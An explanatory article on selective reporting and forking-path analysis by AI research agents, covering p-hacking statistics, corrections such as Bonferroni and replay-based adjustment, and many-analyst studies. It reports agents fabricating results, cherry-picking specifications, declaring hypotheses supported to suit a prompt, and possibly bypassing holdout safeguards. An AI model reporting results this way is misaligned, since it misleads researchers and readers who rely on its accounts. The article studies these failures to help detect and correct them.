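# Selective reporting and forking-path analyses by AI research agents

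## What selective reporting is, and what changes when an agent runs the analyses

Selective reporting means reporting some results and leaving out others because of how they came out. Human researchers have long done this, and research agents now do it too. A research agent is a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, reads the results and writes a report, with little or no human help. Many scientists already use such tools. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents, which are general-purpose systems that read files and write and execute code.

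In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave an agent (Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6) data from an international survey of social attitudes and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They also gave it a persona, a short instruction that supplied a prior belief for or against immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results, and fitted ten more, for ten rounds in all. It then picked one of the 100 models to report. Such a report can describe its sample, control variables and estimate accurately, and anyone who reruns the code will get the same number, but the reader never learns that the agent fitted 99 other models.

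### The p-value and the 5% threshold

Whether the missing 99 matter depends on what a p-value measures. Suppose that immigration had no effect on support for the welfare state. Because survey answers vary by chance, an analysis would still find some association, usually a small one. The p-value is the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed, assuming that no real effect exists and that the rest of the statistical model holds. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. When no real effect exists, an analyst who fixes one analysis in advance and runs it once will therefore get a significant result, called a false positive, about one time in twenty.

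The one-in-twenty false-positive rate applies to a single fixed analysis. A specification is one full set of analytic choices (outcome, sample, controls, model, standard errors), and an agent that fits 100 specifications to data with no effect in them will find, on average, about five significant results. If it reports one of the five and drops the rest, the printed p-value no longer means what the reader thinks it means. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, calls p-values picked this way "essentially uninterpretable". A reader needs to know at least how many analyses the researcher ran, which ones, and how the researcher chose what to report.

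### P-hacking, forking paths, the file drawer and fabrication

P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result, then reporting it as if it were the only analysis run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University, which was known for findings such as larger plates making people overeat. Investigators found that the lab had frequently sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Eighteen of its papers were retracted, and Wansink resigned.

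Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can arrive at the same kind of false result after running only one test. Write *y* for the data, φ for the analytic choices and *T* for the resulting test. A researcher who fixes the choices beforehand computes *T*(*y*; φ). A researcher who goes fishing computes many tests and reports the best, *T*(*y*; φ<sub>best</sub>(*y*)). Gelman and Loken think most researchers compute one test, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), but would have computed a different one if the data had come out differently. These researchers can honestly say "I only ran one analysis", but that doesn't make the p-value valid. A p-value describes how often a result at least this strong would turn up across all the datasets that chance might have produced. If other datasets would have led the researcher to run other tests, each with its own chance of a significant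 result, those chances add to the false-positive rate even though the researcher never ran those tests.

Gelman and Loken's clearest example is a 2013 paper by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied to criticism that they had set out to test exactly one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But a difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another paper in the same journal that year used days 7 to 14, compared them with days 17 to 25, and left out the remaining days. Either rule would have looked like standard practice. A researcher's choices can depend on the data even if the researcher never looks at a p-value. Rubin (2017), writing on *the garden of forking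 paths*, describes a researcher who drops a questionnaire item because it lowers the scale's reliability score in the current sample, but who would have kept it in a sample where it did not.

Gelman and Loken defend judging researchers by what they would have done with data they never saw. They grant that this is odd, but argue that anyone who uses a p-value has already accepted reasoning about hypothetical data. They have more sympathy for the view that a paper should report what turned up, whatever the plan was. They think this is a reasonable way to explore, but that it gives up the claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. They add that multiplicity does the most harm in small, noisy studies and little harm where effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

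The file drawer is the set of studies that nobody reports because they did not "work". Unlike p-hacking, it leaves out whole studies rather than results from the study being reported. A paper can therefore disclose everything about the study it describes, even if that study was the one success in ten attempts.

Fabrication is different from selective reporting. In pilot runs by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, some agents wrote confident reports of results that they had entirely hallucinated, and others repeated published findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset provided. A reader who has the data can expose such numbers by rerunning the code, because no computation produced them. Rerunning the code does not expose selective reporting, because the chosen analysis did produce the reported result and will produce it again.

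### How far ordinary liberties raise the error rate

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to measure how often selective reporting produces false positives. They generated 15,000 samples in which the treatment had no effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and allowed a hypothetical researcher four common liberties. They then counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

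| Liberty taken | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Dropping one of three experimental conditions, or keeping all | 12.6% | 2.8% |
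| Outcome and sample size together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

No single liberty looks alarming, but together they raise the false-positive rate to 60.7%. A stricter threshold helps less than one might hope, because at p < 0.01 the combined rate is still more than twenty times the nominal one. The 60.7% figure makes the harsh assumption that a researcher uses every liberty and always reports the success, but Simmons and colleagues note that real studies offer many more choices than these four.

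They also ran an experiment with real students to show what the result looks like in a written report. In the first version, 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a neutral instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard the other piece (p = 0.040). In the full version, there were 34 students and a third song, and the students answered a dozen questions, including one that asked for the square root of 100. The experimenters checked the results after roughly every ten participants and had set no stopping point. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

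Simmons and colleagues attribute this behaviour to ambiguity and the desire for a significant result, not to malice. Many analytic decisions have no single right answer, and a researcher who wants a significant result will tend to find the convenient answer the most convincing. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found cut-offs for a "too slow" response that ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, all of them defensible. In a later review, Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) date the start of psychology's methodological reform to 2010–2012 and describe the improvements since as dramatic, but they are not neutral judges because they helped start the reform.

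### Where selection enters an agent's work

An agent can make the same choices, and it makes them in a loop. It gets a question and a folder of data, makes a plan, writes code, runs it, reads the output, revises the analysis, and repeats the process until it settles on something to write up. One complete execution is called a run, though the word can also mean a single experiment within that execution. Selection can occur when the agent decides which analyses to try, chooses which result to report, or words the conclusion.

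The choice of what to try is the least visible of these. Gunsilius and colleagues use the example of an agent that studies the effect of a minimum wage on employment and can look at teenagers or adults. The agent sees a larger response among teenagers and makes them the subject of the study. This changes the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis is supposed to estimate, based on the same data that are then used to compute the p-value. The p-value is therefore wrong, even though the agent ran the test correctly, described it accurately, and did not deliberately search for a result. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposite personas got nearly identical results in the first round of ten models. Their results diverged over later rounds, as each agent read its own output and decided what to try next.

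The agent then chooses what to report. In the same experiment, the model it finally picked agreed with its persona more closely than the average model of the last round did, so the final selection added to any agreement that had built up during the search. Agents that do machine-learning research also make this choice through post-hoc selection, in which they pick which experiment to report after seeing its score on data meant to be kept for final testing.

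The last opening for selective reporting is the verdict, the conclusion that an analyst draws from the estimates, such as "hypothesis supported". Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separate the verdict from the earlier steps. They ran two agents on the immigration question, 20 times each, first with a neutral prompt and then with an instruction to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. For Claude Code (Opus 4.7), the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. The distribution of estimates hardly moved, so anyone who checked only the coefficients would have missed the change. Half of the written conclusions under the neutral prompt quoted a decision rule set in advance, for instance that four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. Only two of 20 did so under the biased prompt.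 Codex (GPT-5.5) barely reacted, with supportive verdicts rising from three runs to five, so this is a weakness of particular systems and may not be general.

### What differs from a human analyst

Humans can do everything described so far, and they have. Using an agent mostly makes the analyses cheaper and more numerous. A person needs time, coding skill and some statistical training to search through 100 specifications, and those requirements have always put a rough limit on the search. An agent needs a few minutes and, in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, less than two dollars. *ACORN* (2026), a proposed set of reporting norms for research with AI agents, makes the same point about degrees of freedom, and lists lack of time for oversight as the drawback of speed.

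A user can also run the same agent on the same task fifty times, and the runs will differ because a model's output is partly random. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code produced anywhere from 14 to 107 estimates per run from the same prompt. Bertran and colleagues executed 4,946 runs for a single paper. Someone could generate fifty reports in an afternoon, keep the most attractive one, and leave the other forty-nine unreported.

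The copy that wrote the surviving report may have no record of the discarded runs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains that each session begins with an empty context window (the text available to the model) and that only written notes carry over. So an agent can correctly report that it ran one analysis in its own session, even if 49 earlier sessions were discarded. A human would at least remember the earlier attempts. This difference is shrinking. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stores lessons from them. But this kind of memory is meant to improve agents' work, and it shouldn't be treated as a record of everything they tried.

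An agent's analyses can be easier to check than a person's. Human researchers rarely write down every model they fitted and discarded, but a computer can keep a full-run log, a record of everything an agent executed, including failed and unreported runs, with code, outputs and times. Miao and colleagues conclude that agents make the garden of forking paths easier to search and easier to audit. Gunsilius and colleagues add that one can reset an agent and replay it on altered data to see whether it would have chosen the same analysis, which nobody can do with a person. Both advantages depend on somebody keeping the record, and a log of one session won't show selection that happened between sessions.

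### Why slow replication makes it worse

False positives matter less in fields where others catch them quickly. An agent that writes software, for example, can run the program and see whether it works. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, a position paper from April 2026, contrasts such agents with those that analyse existing data and have no direct access to experiments. It warns that the second kind can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them.

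Checking a finding in laboratory or field science requires new subjects, new samples or another season, and researchers have little incentive to do it. Simmons and colleagues observe that prestigious journals seldom publish exact replications or null findings, and that a failed replication never fully settles the matter because a null result can have many causes. Wansink's lab produced its findings for over a decade, and they shaped public policy before they were discredited. The main survey waves that the agents analysed for the immigration question date from 1996, 2006 and 2016, so testing a claim that an agent produces in fifteen minutes may mean waiting about ten years for a fresh sample.

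## The mathematics of reporting the best of many runs

An agent that searches data with no effect in them needs only one false positive to write a report. The chance of getting at least one is easy to work out if the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Let α be the significance threshold, usually 0.05. When no effect exists, a single test comes out non-significant with probability 1 − α, and *k* independent tests all come out non-significant with probability (1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

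1 − (1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>.

At α = 0.05 this gives 40% for ten tests, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100.

Analyses of a single dataset are rarely independent, because they share the same people and often the same outcome. If chance has pushed one estimate up, it has probably pushed the others up too. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using randomized experiments built from real databases to have no true effect. Eleven language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and several sizes of Gemma 4, each had ten rounds to revise their analysis after seeing the estimated effect and its confidence interval. The models reported a false effect in 11.1% of the experiments, far below the 40% that ten independent tests would give. The rate was 7.5% for their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results,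 so the search added 3.6 percentage points.

These models could change only the background variables they adjusted for, and in a randomized experiment such adjustments usually move the estimate very little. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents many more choices. They simulated a trial of an employment-support programme with 2,000 participants, nine outcomes measured at two dates, and no effect on any of them. The agent could choose the outcome, date, sample and regression, and the prompt asked for a compelling, defensible finding. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. A researcher would need to run about 76 independent tests on each dataset to reach that rate. Given a similar prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 reported significant results 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

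### How far the best estimate overshoots

Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. Suppose *k* independent analyses estimate the same quantity, each is right on average, and their errors follow a normal distribution with the same standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). If the agent reports the largest estimate, that estimate will on average be *m<sub>k</sub>* standard errors above the true value, where *m<sub>k</sub>* is the expected largest value among *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 analyses, *m<sub>k</sub>* is about 1.87, and for 100 it is about 2.51. With a standard error of two percentage points and a true effect of zero, the largest of 100 estimates will average about five percentage points.

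The confidence interval reported with the estimate does not account for the search. A 95% interval around the largest of 100 independent estimates contains the true value only if all 100 estimates fall less than 1.96 standard errors above that value. The probability of this is 0.975<sup>100</sup>, or about 8%.

Correlation between the estimates shrinks the expected overshoot. If every pair of estimates has the same correlation ρ, each error can be split into a part shared by all the estimates and a part unique to one. The shared part raises or lowers every estimate equally, so it does not affect which one is highest, and it averages zero. The expected overshoot therefore comes only from the unique part, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors, and equals √(1 − ρ) · *m<sub>k</sub>*. At ρ = 0.75, this is half the expected overshoot for independent estimates.

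| Analyses tried | Chance of a false positive, independent tests | Overshoot in standard errors, independent | Overshoot in standard errors, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The chance of a false positive also falls. With 100 specifications and ρ = 0.75, it is about 43% instead of 99.4%, which is still more than eight times the nominal rate. The overshoot grows slowly with *k*, and most of it comes from the first few dozen attempts, so an agent can produce a misleading estimate without running thousands of analyses.

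The same arithmetic applies to machine-learning experiments. Suppose an agent builds 20 variants of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and scores them on 1,000 test items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best will score about 80 + 1.87 × 1.26, or 82.4%, on average. A reader would take this for a gain of more than two points, but the same variant would average 80% on fresh items. Real variants tend to fail on the same hard items, which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.75, the best score would average 81.2%. A larger test set reduces the inflation more reliably. With 10,000 items and independent errors, the best score would average 80.7%.

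Choosing the variant with the best score is still sensible if the variants really differ. If their true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the same as the measurement error, the highest-scoring of 20 will score about 83.3% on average, and its true accuracy will be about 81.7%. The agent has found a better classifier, but its score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

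### The share of significant findings that are true

A false-positive rate does not tell a reader how many published findings are false, because that also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the standard calculation. Let *R* be the prior odds, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested. Let power be the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. Among significant findings, the share that are true is

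(power × *R*) / (power × *R* + α).

Suppose 100 of 1,100 hypotheses are true, so that *R* = 0.1. With a power of 0.8, researchers who run one fixed analysis per hypothesis will get 80 true positives from the 100 true hypotheses and 50 false positives from the 1,000 false ones. Of the 130 positive results, 80, or 62%, are true.

Ioannidis extends the formula to *n* independent teams that test the same hypothesis, where a finding is reported if at least one team gets a significant result. The same formula applies to one agent that runs *n* independent analyses and hides the failures. The false-positive rate becomes 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>, and power rises to 1 − (1 − power)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 20 analyses, power is close to 1, so the agent finds all 100 true effects, but it also gets about 642 false positives. The share of significant findings that are true drops to 13.5%. Compared with a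 single fixed analysis, the search adds 612 significant findings, of which only 20 are true.

If people can tell true findings from false ones only by repeating the study, the number of replication attempts needed per true finding is the reciprocal of the share of findings that are true. This number rises from 1.6 to 7.4. The table below gives it for several false-positive rates, all with prior odds of 0.1. The row for He and colleagues assumes a power of 80%. The row for GPT-6-Luna uses 100%, because the agent reported significance in every trial in which Gunsilius and colleagues had added a real effect.

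| Analysis | False-positive rate | Power | Share of findings that are true | Replications per true finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed analysis | 5% | 80% | 62% | 1.6 |
| Ten rounds of adjustment (He and colleagues) | 11.1% | 80% | 42% | 2.4 |
| Best of 100 specifications, ρ = 0.75 | 43% | near 100% | 19% | 5.3 |
| Best of 20 independent looks | 64% | near 100% | 13.5% | 7.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna asked for a compelling finding (Gunsilius and colleagues) | 98% | 100% | 9% | 10.8 |

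In the last row, the share of reported findings that are true is almost the same as the share of all hypotheses that are true (one in eleven). The agent reported significance whether or not an effect existed, so its reports gave the reader almost no information about whether the effect was real.

In software, going from 1.6 checks to 7.4 might add a few minutes. But if one replication takes six months and a laboratory can run only one at a time, it would confirm a true finding about every ten months under the honest procedure, and about every three years and eight months after 20 hidden looks. These figures assume that replications never miss a true effect. With a power of 0.8, they miss a fifth of them, and the number of checks per confirmed finding rises from 1.6 to 2.0 under the honest procedure and from 7.4 to 9.3 after 20 hidden looks.

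Replication works if the people who do it report every result. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) calculate that with prior odds of 0.1, a finding that reaches significance in at least three of ten studies is true 74% of the time if each study has 20% power and 90% of the time if each has 80% power. They warn that these figures assume no selective reporting. One successful, honest replication with 80% power multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 0.8/0.05, or 16, which would raise the 13.5% to about 71%. If the replicating agent also takes 20 hidden looks, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.6 and raises the share to about 20%.

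Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree with Ioannidis that more claims are false than many people suspect, but they call his proof partly circular because his model lets no study provide more than modest evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answers that his equations work with any threshold, and that the share of true findings in his examples ranges from 0.1% to 85% depending on the type of study. The threshold makes a big difference for the agent in the example, because if it takes 20 looks and reports only results with p < 0.001, about 83% of its findings will be true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) notes that other critics consider Ioannidis's assumptions too pessimistic, and that his model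 treats every hypothesis as simply true or false.

The 62% and the 13.5% therefore depend on a guess about *R*, which nobody knows for the hypotheses that agents propose. With even prior odds, they would be 94% and 61%. For any *R*, a significant result from one fixed analysis multiplies the prior odds by 16, while a significant result picked as the best of 20 hidden analyses multiplies them by only 1.6.

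### Choosing each step after seeing the last

The best-of-*k* formulas assume someone could have listed all the analyses beforehand. But an agent usually revises its analysis after reading the previous result. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can overfit (fit chance patterns in one sample) much faster than picking the best result from a fixed list.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) give a simple example in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst has a sample with *d* unrelated measurements, each of which truly averages zero. The analyst flips the sign of every measurement whose sample average is below zero, then combines all *d* into one index with equal weights. Each average is computed correctly, and any index fixed in advance would have a true mean of zero and an ordinary standard error. But after the flips, every measurement's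 chance deviation from zero raises the index. On average, the index lies √(2*d*/π), or about 0.8√*d*, standard errors above zero. For 100 measurements that is 8 standard errors, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100 fixed analyses.

If an analyst fixes *m* questions in advance, the sample needed to answer them all to a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of *m*. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the analyst simply computes averages from the same sample, the sample needed can grow in proportion to *m*. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 would then take about a hundred times as much data, compared with about twice as much if the questions were fixed in advance.

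Machine-learning researchers try to guard against overfitting with a holdout set, data kept back to test the finished model. This works if they use it once. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), a simulated analyst used it twice. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records with 10,000 attributes, and the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the same holdout set. By the best-of-*k* formula, the best of 10,000 independent classifiers fixed in advance would have scored only about 51.9%.

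The 2015 paper describes each analysis as a chain of steps, each taking the data and the outputs of earlier steps as input. Each step may be reliable for any input fixed in advance. But the earlier outputs came from the same data, so by the second step the data are no longer a fresh sample for the question being asked. Bertran and colleagues point out that this describes how agents work, and that overfitting can build up even if no single step looks unsound. An auditor who checks the steps one at a time could therefore miss the overfitting.

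These results are for unfavourable cases, and an agent may do better. The 11.1% measured by He and colleagues also came from adaptive search. When they made the system fix its analysis of each batch of data before seeing that batch's outcomes, the false-positive rate was 6.8%, about the same as with no search. But Dwork and colleagues report that competitions on Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a fixed test set, frequently show significant overfitting when the organisers rescore the entries on unused data.

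The 2015 paper also offers a remedy for overfitting to a holdout set. The analyst can access the holdout data only through a program, which compares each proposed result on the training and holdout sets. If the two agree closely, the program reports only that they agree; otherwise, it returns an answer with random noise added. This reveals so little about the holdout data that the analyst can ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them turn out to be overfitted. For an agent, the method requires keeping the holdout files out of its workspace, since an agent that can open them can bypass the program.

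Optional stopping is a form of adaptive analysis in which the researcher looks at the results to decide when to stop collecting data. Simmons and colleagues simulated a single extra batch of observations, but the false-positive rate rises further with more batches. Testing after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first significant result raises the rate from 5% to about 14%, and ten batches raise it to about 19%. With no limit on the number of batches, a false positive is eventually certain. An AI agent is also using optional stopping when it adds random seeds to a comparison until its preferred method wins.

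*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Meta, where an agent helps staff analyse randomized tests of product changes. Meta now audits completed sessions for several kinds of searching, including extending an experiment after seeing its results.

### Why corrections need more than the final report

The Bonferroni correction for multiple tests divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so an agent that ran 20 analyses should call a result significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays at or below 20 × 0.0025 = 5%. This holds even if the tests are correlated, though the correction is then stricter than it needs to be.

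To use the correction, a reader has to know *k*. A p-value of 0.004 passes if the agent ran ten analyses and fails if it ran 20, and the two reports could be identical. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, finds that typical pipelines keep no record of the comparisons they discard. The correction also assumes that each test has its intended false-positive rate, and dividing a threshold by *k* can't repair badly calibrated tests. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) cites a benchmark on which researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 in a hypothesis-testing agent, and the estimated false-positive rate rose from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%.

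Agents sometimes correct their own results for multiple testing, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this does not restore the error rate, because the data also influence which analyses the agent counts. For example, an agent might look through 18 outcomes, notice that the four health measures look promising, and correct for only those four. In one of their tests on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six welfare questions. It led with the one about support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate", with p = 0.0123, and logged the other five as a "breadth check". A Bonferroni correction for all six raises the p-value to 0.074, which is no longer significant.

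Forking paths are harder to correct for, because even a complete list of the analyses run leaves out those that the agent would have run on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up agent that chooses between two analyses. It picks analysis 1 with probability 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>, where *p*<sub>1</sub> is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise picks analysis 2. If no effect exists, *p*<sub>1</sub> is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But among the datasets where the agent picks analysis 1, the chance that *p*<sub>1</sub> is at most *u* is 2*u* − *u*². At *u* = 0.05 this is 9.75%, nearly double the nominal rate, even though the agent only mildly prefers good results. The correct p-value is 2*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>², but deriving it requires knowing the agent's selection rule, which nobody can state for a real language model.

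However, researchers can estimate the rule by replaying the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues run the code for the reported analysis on many random subsamples of the data and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at least as small as the original. They start fresh copies of the agent on subsamples of both kinds and count how often the copies pick the same analysis. The corrected p-value is *p* × λ, where λ is the probability that the agent picks the analysis when its p-value is at least as small as the original, divided by the overall probability that the agent picks it. If the results don't influence the choice, λ is 1 and the p-value does not change. For the finding about the unemployed, λ was 2.42, so the p-value rose to 0.030 and stayed significant. Bonferroni was too harsh in this case, which is plausible because the six questions were closely related.

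In the simulated employment trial, GPT-6-Luna chose the original analysis again in 10.1% of the favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the unfavourable ones. The median multiplier was 19, about the same as a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests. The correction reduced the false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, but it also reduced power. The corrected test detected a real effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. For a larger effect, the detection rates were 88% with the correction and 99% for the test fixed in advance.

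The method needs many replays, 640 for each analysis in the main simulation, and λ could not be estimated for 19 of the 99 datasets because no replay picked the original analysis again. It measures something different from the m-value, which is the share of defensible analyses of the same data that give a result at least as extreme. It also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, that its selection habits are similar on smaller samples, and that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data. If a user runs fifty sessions and keeps the best one, replaying that session cannot detect the user's selection.

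## Human teams analysing the same data

To judge a reported result, a reader needs some idea of what other analyses the researcher could have defended. One way to find out is to give the same data and hypothesis to many researchers working separately, then compare their analyses and results. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have run several of these many-analyst studies, mostly before research agents existed.

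### Red cards in football

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to send off dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met over their careers, for a total of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from photographs. Each team first worked alone, then commented on other teams' methods without seeing their results, and could revise its analysis before submitting a final report.

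Twenty teams found a significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative effect. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median of 1.31 corresponds to 31% higher odds of a red card for players with the darkest rating than for those with the lightest.

The full range overstates how much the teams' estimates differed. The two highest estimates were very imprecise, with 95% intervals of 1.03 to 11.47 and 0.11 to 78.66, while the middle half of the estimates lay between about 1.2 and 1.4. Most teams therefore agreed on the direction and rough size of the effect. They disagreed about whether it was statistically significant, which is often what readers remember from a paper. If one of the 29 teams, picked at random, had written the only paper on the subject, there would have been a 69% chance of a significant finding.

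The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Every team took the number of games played into account, but the only other variable used in more than half of the analyses was the player's position. Statistical expertise did not explain the spread in results. Among the nine most expert teams, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, and the estimates varied about as much in both groups.

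Silberzahn and colleagues distinguish this problem from p-hacking and from forking paths. Their teams disagreed even though they had a set hypothesis and little reason to want a significant result. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, would not have prevented this, because 29 teams could have registered 29 different plans. The spread in results is not itself a bias, but a dishonest or merely hopeful analyst who ran all 29 analyses could have published either answer with a respectable method.

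### Brain scans, financial markets and immigration

The same thing happens in neuroimaging, where the data are very different. In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and asked them to test nine hypotheses about which regions were active during a gambling task. No two teams processed the scans in the same way. Their yes-or-no answers varied considerably, even among teams whose maps of brain activity were highly correlated at an earlier stage, so small differences late in the analysis were enough to change the answer.

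In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same financial market data. They use the term "nonstandard error", by analogy with the standard error, for how much an estimate varies between teams analysing the same sample. They found that nonstandard errors were sizable and shrank when teams received feedback from peers, and that participants underestimated them.

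A paper normally reports only the standard error. If the nonstandard error is just as large and the two are independent, the total uncertainty about a randomly chosen team's estimate is √2 times the reported figure, or about 41% more.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) coordinated a third study of this kind, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, in which 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended the analysis as it saw fit. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Miao and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues later gave the same question to agents.

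Alizadeh and colleagues drew a random sample of 20 of these teams and gave each team equal weight. In 58.5% of the models, the 95% interval included zero, meaning there was no clear effect. Another 22.1% showed a significant negative effect and 19.4% a significant positive one, so a researcher could have found a model to cite for either side.

Across the 73 teams, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the team concluded, so teams with similar test results could reach different conclusions.

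Breznau and colleagues also recorded every decision they could identify in each team's workflow, but more than 95% of the variance in the numerical results remained unexplained. They looked mainly at decisions one at a time. In a later simulation of the possible analyses, combinations of choices explained much of the variation that single choices did not. Someone reading a single paper can therefore infer little about the direction of its result from the type of regression the team used.

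### Whether researchers found what they believed

The original studies found little sign that teams' prior beliefs steered their analyses towards the effects they expected. In the red-card study, the correlation between the team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data and their final estimates was 0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.49. With only 29 teams, the study could not rule out a moderate effect of prior belief. The correlation was 0.43 for the leaders' beliefs after the analysis, which suggests that they changed their minds to fit their results. Breznau and colleagues likewise report that expertise, prior beliefs and expectations barely predicted the outcomes.

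In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reached a different conclusion from the same immigration data. Before the analysis, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to classify 71 teams as anti-immigration (nine), moderate (31) or pro-immigration (31). They compared the teams' 1,253 estimates of how immigration affects support for social programmes. After adjusting for the researchers' academic disciplines, experience and team size, they found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than those of anti-immigration teams (p = 0.008).

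They give a good reason why the 2022 analysis could have missed this. It compared teams with different beliefs while holding their model specifications constant. But if beliefs affect results, they presumably do so by changing which specification a researcher picks, so comparing only teams that made the same choices would remove the effect the comparison was supposed to detect.

Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five choices:

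- whether to merge the survey questions about jobs, health and other programmes into one index
- whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants in a country or as the yearly inflow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include all available countries
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices, and differences between the combinations accounted for 68% of the gap. That percentage may be too high because Borjas and Breznau scored each combination by the average estimate of the models that used it. If only one team used a combination, its score comes entirely from that team's own results.

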